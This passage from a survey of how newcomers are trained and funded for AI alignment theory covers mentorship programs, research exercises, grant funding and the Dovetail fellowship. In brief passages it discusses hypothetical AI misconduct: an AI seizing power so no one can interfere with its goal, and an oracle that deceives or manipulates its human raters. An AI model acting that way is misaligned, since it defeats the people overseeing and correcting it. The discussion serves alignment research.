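| They can fail and try again | Apollo engineers tested parts until they stopped breaking | One failure could be a catastrophe |
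| The future resembles an average of present possibilities | Gas molecules in a box | An AI pursuing a goal makes improbable outcomes probable |
| They can study the problem in isolation | Physics experiments | An AI could exploit details the model leaves out, as some attackers read secrets from a processor's power use |
| A push has a predictable effect | Structural engineering | The system may reach the same result another way, as some cancers adapt when a drug blocks one pathway |

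Students have to consider the doubts in the last column, but they don't have to accept them. For example, a student might prove that a safety scheme works against any AI below a certain level of ability. Shimi would accept this as a step towards removing the limit, showing that real systems will stay under it, or forcing them to, but not if the student chose the limit because it made the proof work. The assumptions also affect each other. A researcher who cannot experiment on a dangerous AI might suggest waiting until one exists, but that makes sense only if the first attempt can safely fail.

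In the second week, Shimi taught his own abstraction of the alignment problem, "unbounded atomic optimization". Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) defines optimization as pushing the world towards some set of states. Optimization is unbounded if nobody knows where its limit is, and atomic if nobody can interrupt it in practice. For example, the AI might act too fast, or stopping it might require an agreement that countries cannot reach.

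Shimi's example is a request for 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current number. An AI could meet this modest goal without doing anything drastic. But suppose the owner also wants near certainty that the AI will succeed and keep succeeding. Once the factories are running, the AI's only use for more power is to make failure less likely, and one way to do that is to rearrange the world so that no one can interfere. A student can then look for the weakest step in this argument. Perhaps real goals don't demand such certainty, or perhaps a designer could write one that doesn't.

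This is a good exercise, but it isn't neutral. Shimi designed the abstraction to cover several researchers' scenarios, so it is less restrictive than any one of them. But someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with many chances to correct it, would dispute the word "atomic" before starting the exercise. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* describes how even a productive method can become rigid when researchers stop seeing it as one way of working and start treating it as part of the world.

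### Wentworth's exercises

In 2021 Wentworth took on an apprentice, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Despite its title, *The Apprentice Experiment* was a trial of teaching research method. The two practised on problems outside alignment because Wentworth thought alignment was an especially hard field to learn in.

He argued that a lack of specialised knowledge never holds up work on a problem nobody understands, since otherwise the specialists would already be solving it. He thought the work depends on skill at finding structure where there is none yet. He also doubted that anyone could simply recruit people with all the necessary skills. If one person in five has each of four skills, and the skills are independent, a recruiter has to test about 5⁴ = 625 people to find one with all four, whereas teaching four skills should take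 only about four times as long as teaching one. The skills are probably correlated, which would make recruitment easier, but the argument for training still holds when the list of skills is long.

Experts are so used to some of those skills that they can't explain them, so Wentworth wanted the student to watch him work every day. He also hoped for the large gains that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had reported from one-to-one tutoring. Bloom's pupils were learning school material with known answers, so his result is weak support for tutoring in a field where the teacher doesn't know the answers either.

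Wentworth later wrote that the experiment's practice on hard problems never properly started. He partly blamed himself for letting Aysajan choose what to work on, and thought he should have assigned problems at first and let Aysajan choose later.

In summer 2022 Wentworth trained three-person teams at SERI MATS. He describes the exercises in *MATS Models*, and he had already tested about half of them with Aysajan. Some examples:

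- One person reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and gives a concrete example after every sentence. A partner keeps complaining that the examples are too vague. Wentworth found that practically nobody complains enough.
- Participants take a concept such as stable equilibrium and find three cases that don't resemble any they had thought of before.
- They take a proposal and ask what everyday experience already shows about it. For the idea of having AIs debate in front of a human judge, the comparison was jury trials. Wentworth thinks the mistakes juries make are a bad sign for the proposal.
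- They estimate how long each part of a program will take to run, then run it.

The conjecture workshop is closest to a theorist's daily work. One person starts with a story, such as getting ten people to the same party, which only works if every invitation gives the same time and place. The person generalises this to the claim that a system can steer the world into a small set of outcomes only if its actions "point in the same direction", then tries to write the claim as mathematics. A partner asks for examples and summarises but never suggests ideas, because a suggestion can easily replace a half-formed intuition by accident. Finally, they imagine variations of the party and check whether the mathematics allows them too.

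This workshop failed with the next group. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant named Rohan describes that group's course, which met online four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. Rohan couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, so he used a statement that didn't really make sense. Wentworth replied that many people in the group had defined a concept mathematically but never claimed that anything followed from it. In the party example, they would have defined what it means for actions to agree, without conjecturing that every successful host's actions must agree. He had run the workshop before with different people and had not realised that this group needed the distinction explained.

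### Building a proposal and breaking it

Wentworth also had his teams write out a "game tree of alignment", in which they listed proposals, objections, repairs, and objections to the repairs. *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk* (2023) describes a version for one proposal at a time and gives an example:

1. The builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions. It would be valuable, and because it has no agency it would have no reason to act against anyone.
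2. The breaker asks what happens six months later, when a competing lab builds an AI that does act in the world. The oracle may be safe, but it has done nothing to prevent the disaster.
3. The builder repairs the plan by training the oracle to predict whether a given research program would have catastrophic consequences, and what might persuade the people running it to stop.

The published example ends there, but a partner could continue with a counterexample that Abram Demski discusses in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. When people train an AI by rating it, an AI that behaves as they want and one that has learned what earns good ratings can both fit the ratings. The people training the oracle usually can't find out whether a research program would have ended in catastrophe, so an oracle that predicts what they will believe could score as well as one that predicts the truth. The builder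 might then let people rate imagined cases too, so that they can give a low rating to one where the AI deceives its raters. Demski considers this real progress, but the AI might still manipulate the people rating the imagined cases.

By now the pair would have to decide what they meant by "no agency" in the first step. Demski thinks this is how an informal game can lead to agent foundations, because words like "agent", "optimization" and "values" keep coming up in the arguments, and players can't judge their plans properly until someone defines those terms.

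Wentworth wanted the exercise to save time. He believes most newcomers waste years on minor problems or dead ends, and that a few central problems become visible only after many proposals have failed for the same reason. His main example is the difficulty of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. He says that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano all reached this problem by different routes, and that Christiano did so within months of adopting the method of building and breaking, after years on other approaches. This is suggestive, but Christiano was not a beginner, and Wentworth himself judged the earlier approaches to be dead ends. Shimi hoped that teaching method would lead people to new approaches, whereas Wentworth hoped it would bring them to the same few problems sooner.

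Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the game can make people too pessimistic. A breaker raises a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and after several rounds the plan is contorted, although the simple version might have been fine. He would rather find out by experiment when the danger is real. Demski answered that the builder is free to argue back, and wondered whether the problem was how people play. That may not make much difference for beginners, who are least able to tell a decisive objection from a weak one.

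Rohan found that playing quickly requires already knowing the existing proposals and their weaknesses. In one group's *Alignment Game Tree*, an objection to learning human values from data is "How do we know we've trained this properly?" The question is fair, but it applies to almost anything that involves training, so it doesn't help to choose between proposals. When about 15 people in the summer program wrote a tree together, many complained that it was unmanageable. An experienced partner would help with both problems, but such partners are scarce.

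### What a ready-made agenda supplies

Apprentices don't need to find their own problems. Kosoy's essay on her agenda named some research directions, and she said in *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship* that she had since collected more "shovel ready" problems. The mentorship program she proposed in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) would have required participants to choose a project, alone or in a group, from a list she provided. Her teaching material includes a reading list and the *Video Lectures on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she recorded for her MATS scholars, although the lectures leave out some important parts of the theory.

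A supervisor like Kosoy can also tell a student whether a proof is valid, whether the result is new and whether a better bound seems possible. She and her students share definitions, so they don't have to explain terms such as regret. At Refine, by contrast, Shimi put a good deal of effort into working out how each participant's idea related to alignment. Because the problems are connected, a small result can also be useful to the next person, as Kosoy's thesis was for her later work with Alex Appel.

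Some evidence suggests that this can work within a program of ordinary length. In *Agent Foundations Track in MATS*, Kosoy linked to three pieces of work by her scholars from the winter 2022 cohort, said the most impressive one was still unpublished, and reported that one scholar had taken a long-term position working on the agenda. She did not say how many scholars she had mentored or what the others did.

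Apprenticeship depends heavily on the mentor's time and money. The program planned for 2025 did not run that year because Kosoy had no funding for it. She explained this in the EA Forum copy of *Gauging Interest* and referred interested readers to the PIBBSS fellowship instead. Vinayak Pathak, who had asked to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply, still became her co-author on the October 2026 paper.

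Programs that offer ready-made projects can still give participants a choice. In one stream of experimental research in MATS's *Summer 2026* program, mentors pitch projects, participants can pitch their own, and the organisers match people by interest. Many participants then get more funding and mentorship to finish their projects, usually with a paper. Even ready-made projects in a field where experiments give quick answers often take longer than the program.

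### One newcomer with three months

A mathematics graduate new to alignment who spent three months as Kosoy's apprentice might spend about six weeks on background, if Dovetail's estimate for agent foundations applies here, leaving six or seven weeks for one problem. The graduate would probably produce a lemma, a special case or a partial proof, any of which Kosoy could check.

If the agenda later turns out to be wrong about alignment, the proof is still correct, and people who study learning algorithms may find it useful. The graduate also keeps knowledge of probability and learning theory that many other jobs require. The more specialised definitions would be much less useful. The graduate would also have had no practice in choosing a problem, which would then matter a great deal. Someone who had spent three months on the agenda would lose little, but someone who had spent five years on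 it would have far more to relearn.

With Wentworth, the same graduate would spend three weeks on exercises, as his summer group did, and have about ten weeks left. The graduate would gain a wider view of the field and some useful habits. But it would be hard to check how much they had improved, because the exercises with clear answers are the furthest from alignment. These include the running-time estimates and a session in which groups predict where a ball will land after rolling off a toy track. Wentworth says he has no idea whether his workshops teach lasting skills, though people report that doing each one once is valuable. If the skills do last, the graduate can use them on any agenda, which is the main attraction of this approach.

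Wentworth thinks three months is too short. To produce researchers with skills like his own, he would want about a year, with much more technical study and long attempts at famously hard problems. He has spent at least a month each on several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factorization, and he insists that the aim must be to solve the problem outright. A year of such training is expensive, and the person may never work on alignment.

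The bigger danger of method training is that graduates will have no problem to use it on. Aysajan's practice stalled partly because he was free to choose his problems. Rohan found the final weeks useful, but he couldn't make a very good plan because he was unsure how to divide his time between learning and research. He thought Wentworth's feedback would have been more useful on a more concrete plan. These are only two people, but Shimi also concluded that Refine had needed more structure at the start. So both main teachers of method, Shimi and Wentworth, came to want more direction for beginners, and Wentworth wanted to assign problems. Most newcomers with only three months would probably do better to start with an assigned problem. Assigned problems don't have to come from a single agenda, and the teacher can leave problem choice until the student has solved something.

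The best choice for one newcomer may still be bad for the field. If every beginner learns from one of a few mentors, most of the next generation will work on those mentors' ideas. How much this matters depends on how good the ideas are. Kosoy calls her agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem, and if she is right, sending talented mathematicians elsewhere would be a waste. Shimi would not have bet on any existing proposal, so he had good reason to want more of them. But a commenter on his essay warned that people who aim directly at variety may produce wacky approaches and abandon careful thinking too early. The commenter preferred to support many careful thinkers and let variety come from their work.

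### Evidence that could decide between them

No program appears to have compared the two approaches directly. MATS came close in the winter of 2022, when Wentworth was running his exercises and Kosoy was mentoring scholars on her agenda. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The published evidence is mainly Kosoy's short list of successes and Rohan's account of the exercises, and these two sources can't be compared with each other.

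A fair test would randomly assign similar applicants to each approach and give them the same number of hours with a mentor. Researchers from several agendas would then judge the work without knowing how the participants had trained. They would judge it at the end of the program and again two or three years later, because apprentices should have more to show at first. The case for method training is weak unless its graduates are later better than the apprentices at choosing problems and at moving to a new one when an approach fails.

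Such a test would be too large for any of the small programs. If 20% of people became independent researchers after one kind of training and 40% after the other, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or 32 cohorts the size of Refine's in total. An easier option would be to trace people whose agenda has failed, such as staff from the project MIRI gave up in 2020, and ask which of their skills they still use.

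## Independent research grants and the funding losses after 2022

A newcomer to alignment theory can also apply for a grant to work alone, without a teacher. The LTFF was the best-known source of such funding. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant was about $42,000, but these figures include grants to organisations and for subjects other than AI.

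### How a grant works

An applicant for an independent research grant proposes some work, how long it will take and a budget. An early LTFF call, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, was for projects needing roughly $10,000 to $100,000. One example was spending a few months on an open problem in alignment and producing a few blog posts.

One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, two of the managers, described this process to donors in 2023. In the year to March 2023, the fund had approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of $34,600. Half of applicants got an answer within 29 days, according to Bergal and colleagues.

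Oliver Habryka, another manager, usually started from what the person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He wanted grants to be large enough to keep some talented people from going to companies, but not so large that they attracted people who hoped to get away with little visible progress. He also thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes.

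Lightspeed Grants, which ran a round in 2023, promised a decision within 60 days and offered a faster route for urgent cases. In both Lightspeed and SFF rounds, each evaluator stated how valuable more money for each project would be, and an algorithm let the evaluators take turns allocating money instead of averaging their scores (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. A theory project scored 5, 1 and 0 by three evaluators would average 2, which was too low for the LTFF after November 2022, but under the SFF and Lightspeed system the evaluator who gave it a 5 could still put money into it. That should help unusual theoretical work, which few evaluators can judge for themselves.

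On Manifund, applicants post their projects publicly, and donors decide whether to fund them. Some donors are "regrantors", who use their own judgment to spend a budget Manifund has given them. Manifund checks that a project is legitimate and legal, then credits the money to the recipient's account.

Grantees had few formal duties after being funded. They sent the LTFF's parent charity short reviews of their work, but the LTFF mainly checked their progress when they applied again. In 2019 it renewed a grant to Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting, partly because it liked her unpublished drafts. It also gave Alex Turner three grants of about $30,000 each from 2020 to 2022, and then approved $220,000 for a full year.

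### Grants to theorists

The table lists some grants for agent foundations and related theory.

| Recipient | Source and year | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | LTFF, 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for agents that are part of their world |
| Daniel Demski | LTFF, 2019 | $30,000 | Agent foundations, starting with a paper on decision theory |
| John Wentworth | A private funder, 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research |
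| Vanessa Kosoy | LTFF, 2022–23 | $100,000 | Half her stipend for two years; MIRI paid the other half |
| Jha | Lightspeed, 2023 | $100,400 | Agent foundations |
| Hebbar | Lightspeed, 2023 | $269,200 | Theory of cognition |
| Fox | Lightspeed, 2023 | $32,500 | Research on agency |

Lightspeed also supported organisations. Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake founded after Refine, was due $713,000 from Lightspeed and an advance grant linked to SFF's round. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant data, lists a $52,000 Manifund grant for an agenda on building world models that people can interpret.

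Both 2019 grants depended on MIRI's summer program. Wentworth had proposed research directions there that excited MIRI's researchers, and several of them had since commented favourably on his posts. Daniel Demski (not Abram Demski, who lectured in Prague) had attended in 2017 and 2018, and his paper grew out of discussions there. He planned to derive an agent's probabilities and values from its preferences about its actions in each possible world, and hoped to need fewer assumptions than the standard theory. Habryka based his recommendation on the opinions of researchers who knew the work.

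He evaluated Kosoy in much the same way. He had engaged little with her agenda and had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on the understanding she showed in online discussions. This is reasonable for a grantmaker who cannot check the mathematics, but it is hard on newcomers who know nobody in the field. When MIRI's summer program ended, they also lost a place to meet the people whose opinions funders trusted.

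Freedom to change direction is one of the main attractions of a grant, but it can also make the grant harder to approve. In its *December 2021* report, the Long-Term Future Fund was enthusiastic about giving Wentworth time for open-ended research. But his 2021 proposal was general, and the fund worried that some of the work might fall outside what it could legally or formally support, so it recommended the grant to a private funder.

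### The shock of November 2022

FTX's Future Fund had existed for nine months when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reported that some researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and that others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. People living on a grant could therefore lose future income and also be afraid to spend money they already had. The clearest example among the small theory projects is ALTER, which eventually returned about two-thirds of its grant. It is unclear how many individual theorists were in the same position.

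The collapse also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund, because applicants to other funders now competed for less money. The LTFF raised its funding threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 that November and to 2.9 in July 2023. By then it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. It had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still passed its threshold.

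Growing demand, as well as FTX's collapse, made grants harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, and its managers thought the quality had also improved. Some applicants would have missed out even if donations had stayed the same.

Zhang and Parikh listed invented but representative grants to show donors what the fund could afford at different budgets. One was $85,000 for a computer-science PhD graduate to move into agent foundations for a year. The fund had already paid this person to learn machine-learning safety, without substantial results. It would have approved the new grant under the threshold it used before November 2022, but not under the later ones. But it would have given a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science $55,000 to study how advanced models fail, even if it had almost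 nothing to spend.

So the example does not show that the LTFF disliked theory. The higher threshold mainly hurt people with weak or no track records. Zhang thought a typical recent graduate from a strong university, with an unexceptional proposal for independent research, would have been just above the old threshold and a bit below the next one. Many people fit that description when they first try to enter alignment theory. AI Safety Camp, which served similar people, had a funding crisis a year later.

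New sources replaced some of the lost money. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants in 2023, and Manifund began regranting that year. But some funders shared donors, so a theorist who applied to several could still depend on one or two donors. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, also paid for the Lightspeed grants, and he gave the LTFF about $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed that year. Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, had provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

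### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund went back to fixed rounds after a period of assessing applications as they came in. It set a deadline of February 15, promised decisions by the end of March, and expected to pay most grants by the end of April. The fund thought there were now many more good projects to fund, but that money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible.

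This timetable is awkward for a theorist with a six-month grant. To avoid a gap in income, they have to reapply about two and a half months before the money runs out, which leaves three and a half months to produce something worth showing. A newcomer who needed Dovetail's six weeks of background reading would have only about nine weeks of original work to show, assuming a round closes at the right time.

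By 2026, far more money was available for AI safety in general. The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. It announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), with $52 million of that dependent on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution planned to pass on a small part of the money to alignment researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving said it was making larger grants, deciding faster and encouraging grantees to consider larger budgets. This helps theorists whom an organisation like Resolution would hire, but does little for someone who wants $30,000 to work alone.

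Governments had also become a larger source of money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had gathered £27 million from several partners for its Alignment Project. More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions entered the first round, and the institute had announced 60 grantees. Even if some grantees work on theory, the competition is probably easier for university researchers to enter than for independent ones.

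The LTFF announced its closure by August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that many other funders now worked in AI safety and that the managers considered their other projects more valuable. He added that some of the grants he was most excited about, including those to individuals, created legal work and risk for the parent charity, and that he had gradually begun to choose grants partly by what the charity could easily handle.

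Individuals still had places to apply. The LTFF was sending about $0.9 million of its remaining $3.7 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and most of the rest to existing applicants and a new platform. The Transformative AI Fund expects to make grants of less than $150,000 and accepts applications at any time. Its managers believe the field mainly lacks organisations, so they may be more interested in founders than in theorists working alone, though they invite both to apply.

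Habryka's new platform, *Lightcone Commons*, uses the same allocation method as SFF, with a round planned every three months. He expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round and promised recommendations by October 22, 2026. Tallinn is again among the largest donors, along with Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. SFF planned to give $20–40 million in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). None of this money is reserved for agent foundations, so the larger totals do not guarantee more funding for the field.

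### How past grantees did

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) is the most careful review of individual grants. It covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, then compared what he found with what could have been expected from the grant.

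| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grantees about whom there was little information also succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. If those are included, the success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

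Sempere at first suspected that grantees he could not find online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An online search may not distinguish a theorist who worked for a year without publishing from one who gave up after a month. He also made most of the judgments alone, and he kept the individual assessments private to avoid embarrassing people who had taken a reasonable risk.

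His two published examples were a maker of videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow, so the review provides little evidence about theorists. But he noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they sought funding for seemed to do much better. This pattern fits the LTFF's reliance on references and past posts. It may also partly reflect his method, because people who have published are easier to find online.

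In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), Manifund instead describes its best grants and argues that a few big successes can justify a whole program. Its main example is a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, which Refine's Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped to start and which later merged into Resolution. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with $32 million, or a fifth, of Resolution's grant. That $32 million is 53 times the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. Applying the same multiple to its $143,000 grant, Manifund values its own contribution at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

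The calculation measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, not how much its research helped, and the one-fifth share is a guess. It is still a fair argument for donors, who can accept many failures in return for one success like Timaeus. But a newcomer cannot use it to estimate how likely a grant is to succeed.

### A grant or a place in a program

An independent grant is not always cheaper than a program. Wentworth's $50,000 for six months comes to about $8,300 a month, and Kosoy's full stipend was probably about the same, while MIRI's interns in 2018 cost about $7,600 a month each. Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher, worked for six months on $25,000 from Manifund, or about $4,200 a month.

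| | Independent grant | Refine | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person per month | $4,200 for Bloom, $8,300 for Wentworth, $18,300 for Turner's 2023 grant | $3,000 stipend, plus housing, travel and Shimi's time | About $150 in the budget edition, for part-time work without pay |
| Choice of problem | The applicant's, if a funder agrees | The participant's | Mostly the project lead's |
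| Supervision | Often none before the next application | Regular criticism from Shimi | A project lead who may be new too |
| Contact with others | Whatever the grantee arranges | Four other participants, in person | A small online team |

These costs are not quite comparable. The grant figures leave out the time of fund managers and of any researchers who comment on the work unpaid. The grants also pay people at very different stages of their careers.

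Turner best illustrates the case for simply giving strong theorists money and time. Habryka disagreed with the directions Turner chose, including his attempts to prove when AI systems would seek power. But Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from such approaches, and Habryka came to consider these grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. A supervisor with Habryka's views might have steered Turner elsewhere, and a program's lectures and deadlines could easily waste the time of a researcher like him.

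Yet Turner still had contact with other researchers. One of his grants supplemented a fellowship at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and Habryka valued his contributions to other people's discussions. Wentworth's posts received detailed comments from leading researchers, and Kosoy had MIRI's support. They could work independently because they were already good enough to attract criticism without a program arranging it. Their success is also easy to see, whereas theorists who got stuck alone may be among the people nobody can find online.

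Most newcomers are in a worse position. When a newcomer starts work on the wrong definition, a partner can point this out the same afternoon. A funder may notice six months later, and will probably just decline to renew the grant. Managers who handle 90 applications a month cannot do much more.

It is harder to say how often isolation damages people's health or motivation. In 2019 the LTFF gave a therapist $40,000 to work with people in the field, because it knew of many who struggled with depression and anxiety. But many of those people were full-time employees, so the grant is not evidence that working alone caused their struggles.

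For most beginners, a program or a mentor is the better first step, and a grant makes more sense once someone can judge their work and vouch for it. A grant can also include contact with other researchers. In the same round as the therapist's grant, the LTFF gave Joe Collman $10,000 for a solo project guided by David Krueger, an established alignment researcher. It also gave the mathematician Vojtěch Kovařík $43,000 to spend a year visiting several research organisations. Funders could offer similar arrangements to newcomers in agent foundations, although experienced theorists would still need to have time for the newcomers.

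## Dovetail: from volunteer project to paid fellowship, 2024 to 2026

Alex Altair funded his first paid fellowship, which he advertised in September 2024, with a $60,000 grant from the LTFF. He could have kept all of it as his own salary, but he spent it on newcomers because he still wanted to find out whether he should lead a research group. The fellowship was structured much like his project at AI Safety Camp, but this time he paid people, the applicants were more committed to agent foundations, and they could stay longer if things went well. He named the group Dovetail.

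### The first four fellows

Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, according to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). A fourth fellow came from his camp team. He turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help. Some had interests too far from his own. Others seemed to be applying to anything related to AI, and he suspected they had seen the advertisement in one of the larger Slack groups. He was still impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money to give out.

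The fellows already knew a lot of mathematics. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, Alfred Harwood had a physics PhD from University College London and had discovered agent foundations through AI Safety Camp in January 2024. He was almost certainly the fellow from Altair's team. Daniel C was doing a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate in São Paulo, and Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard.

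Altair paid $25 an hour and let the fellows choose their hours. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on their pay, which covers 960 hours, or 240 per fellow. That is six full-time weeks, spread over about three months. He had budgeted for more hours, so he could afford to extend the fellowship by another four months (a footnote of his says three). He had also spent $3,840 on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and recorded talks. This left about $32,000, enough for nearly 1,300 more hours at the same rate. These sums do not include a salary for Altair.

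Altair concluded that it "still takes about three months to on-board people". By the following autumn, Dovetail was telling applicants that it took about six weeks. The two estimates are consistent if the first fellows were typical, since their three months included only six weeks of full-time work. After six weeks, Dovetail expects people only to know enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems, not to be able to solve one.

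### Explainers and no papers

The four fellows wrote eight posts during the first three months. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that the fellows had not yet expressed mathematically. Altair also tried to hire contractors to write two known proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, but the work would have cost too much.

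Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes explainers on the internal model principle, a result from control theory. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels a regular disturbance must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. For example, a device that holds a ship's antenna steady against regular waves needs an internal component that oscillates at the same rate as the waves. The principle interests agent-foundations researchers because it connects what a system can do with what it must contain. Its usual one-sentence summary uses several terms that newcomers need explained.

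Altair encouraged this kind of writing because newcomers have to read the papers anyway, and trying to explain them shows people what they haven't understood. He admitted that it took time away from new research.

He said the group lacked papers because it had no results that deserved one. He thought some people could have made papers out of what the fellows had, but that these would mostly have wasted readers' time. He considered it a mistake that the alignment researchers around LessWrong did so little academic publishing. He partly blamed the slow pace of theory, and added that a professor with an established lab can more easily carve out a project that yields a paper in three months.

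He also blamed himself. He knew of people who had taken three months to produce the kind of results he wanted, and he had not produced one in three years of research. He had some evidence of ability, since he was successfully teaching himself graduate mathematics and could follow and contribute to technical conversations. Funders and fellows had also chosen to support him, but he gave this limited weight because he had seen other people repeatedly attract money and followers without, in his opinion, using them well.

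The most serious problem he reported was that he could not keep up with four technical projects at once, even when he had assigned them. If a mentor loses track of a project, he can't warn a newcomer who is using the wrong definition.

Altair had let people choose the projects that interested them most, and all four chose different ones. He later regretted this because it reduced collaboration and made him less useful. He thought some fellows would have been equally happy with another project, so he could have grouped them. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks, since the weekly meetings were mostly too short for everyone to follow the others' work. The fellows did organise their own sessions to read papers and textbooks together, which Altair thought worked well. Like Shimi and Wentworth, he had given beginners a lot of freedom and came to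 want more structure.

### The 2025 fellowship

Dovetail's next funding came from ARIA's opportunity seeds, small grants outside the agency's main programmes. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised awards of £10,000 to £500,000 for projects of up to two years, with applications due in February 2025. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 funded projects, including Dovetail, Timaeus and Kosoy's group CORAL, but does not give the size of Dovetail's grant. The project is in Harwood's name. He had gone from camp volunteer to paid fellow to co-leader in under two years. This is probably the best result of Altair's early experiments, although Harwood already had a doctorate when he started.

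The terms of the fellowship changed with each round.

| | First fellowship, 2024–25 | Second, from autumn 2025 | Third, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | LTFF | ARIA | ARIA |
| Length | Three months, then an extension | Ten weeks, with up to a year for some | Ten weeks, with an extension only if money allowed |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £62,400 a year, pro rata (£30 an hour) |
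| Location | Fellows from several countries | UK preferred | UK residents only |
| Leaders | Altair | Harwood and Altair | Harwood and Altair |

For the second round, Dovetail wanted roughly four to six people besides the leaders. Applicants had a short interview, then a longer one in which they worked out possible projects with Harwood and Altair. They then spent six to ten hours writing a proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200, and discussed it in a final interview. This let the leaders see how each applicant approached a vague problem, and let applicants find out whether they liked the work. Fellows could suggest their own projects if these fitted Dovetail's research program, so the fellowship was somewhere between an incubator and an apprenticeship.

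Full-time fellows would earn about £6,900 over the ten weeks. Fellows could also work half-time, but that came to only 200 hours, less than the first fellows had needed to get started. The possible extension to a year therefore mattered a lot for half-time fellows.

Dovetail's projects varied considerably in difficulty. One was to write an explanation of a 1983 theorem about the complexity of a dynamical system's path. Another was to make progress on formalising the "fragility of value", the idea that a future which gets human values slightly wrong could lose most of what people care about. A third was to extend a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about how the information a controller has about a system limits how much it can reduce the system's disorder. Dovetail wanted a version that covered several time steps or measured usefulness instead of disorder.

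The project that led to a paper started from the theorem of Richens and colleagues on world models.

### The world-model theorem

In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail says it wants to formalise the arguments for AI risk because informal ones give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely. Many of these arguments assume that a capable AI will understand the world well enough to plan in it. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this assumption for a simple kind of environment.

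Their environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). An approximate list of these probabilities is a world model, because anyone who has the list can use it to simulate the environment.

The agent receives goals made from simple instructions to bring about some state now, next or eventually. A goal can combine several instructions in sequence and can include alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of instructions in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume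 nothing about the agent's internal workings.

The proof works by offering the agent bets and watching which side it takes. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this number from the robot's behaviour alone. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can raise its right arm first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. After raising an arm, the robot can only push, so its chance of success depends on which arm it chose.

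| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

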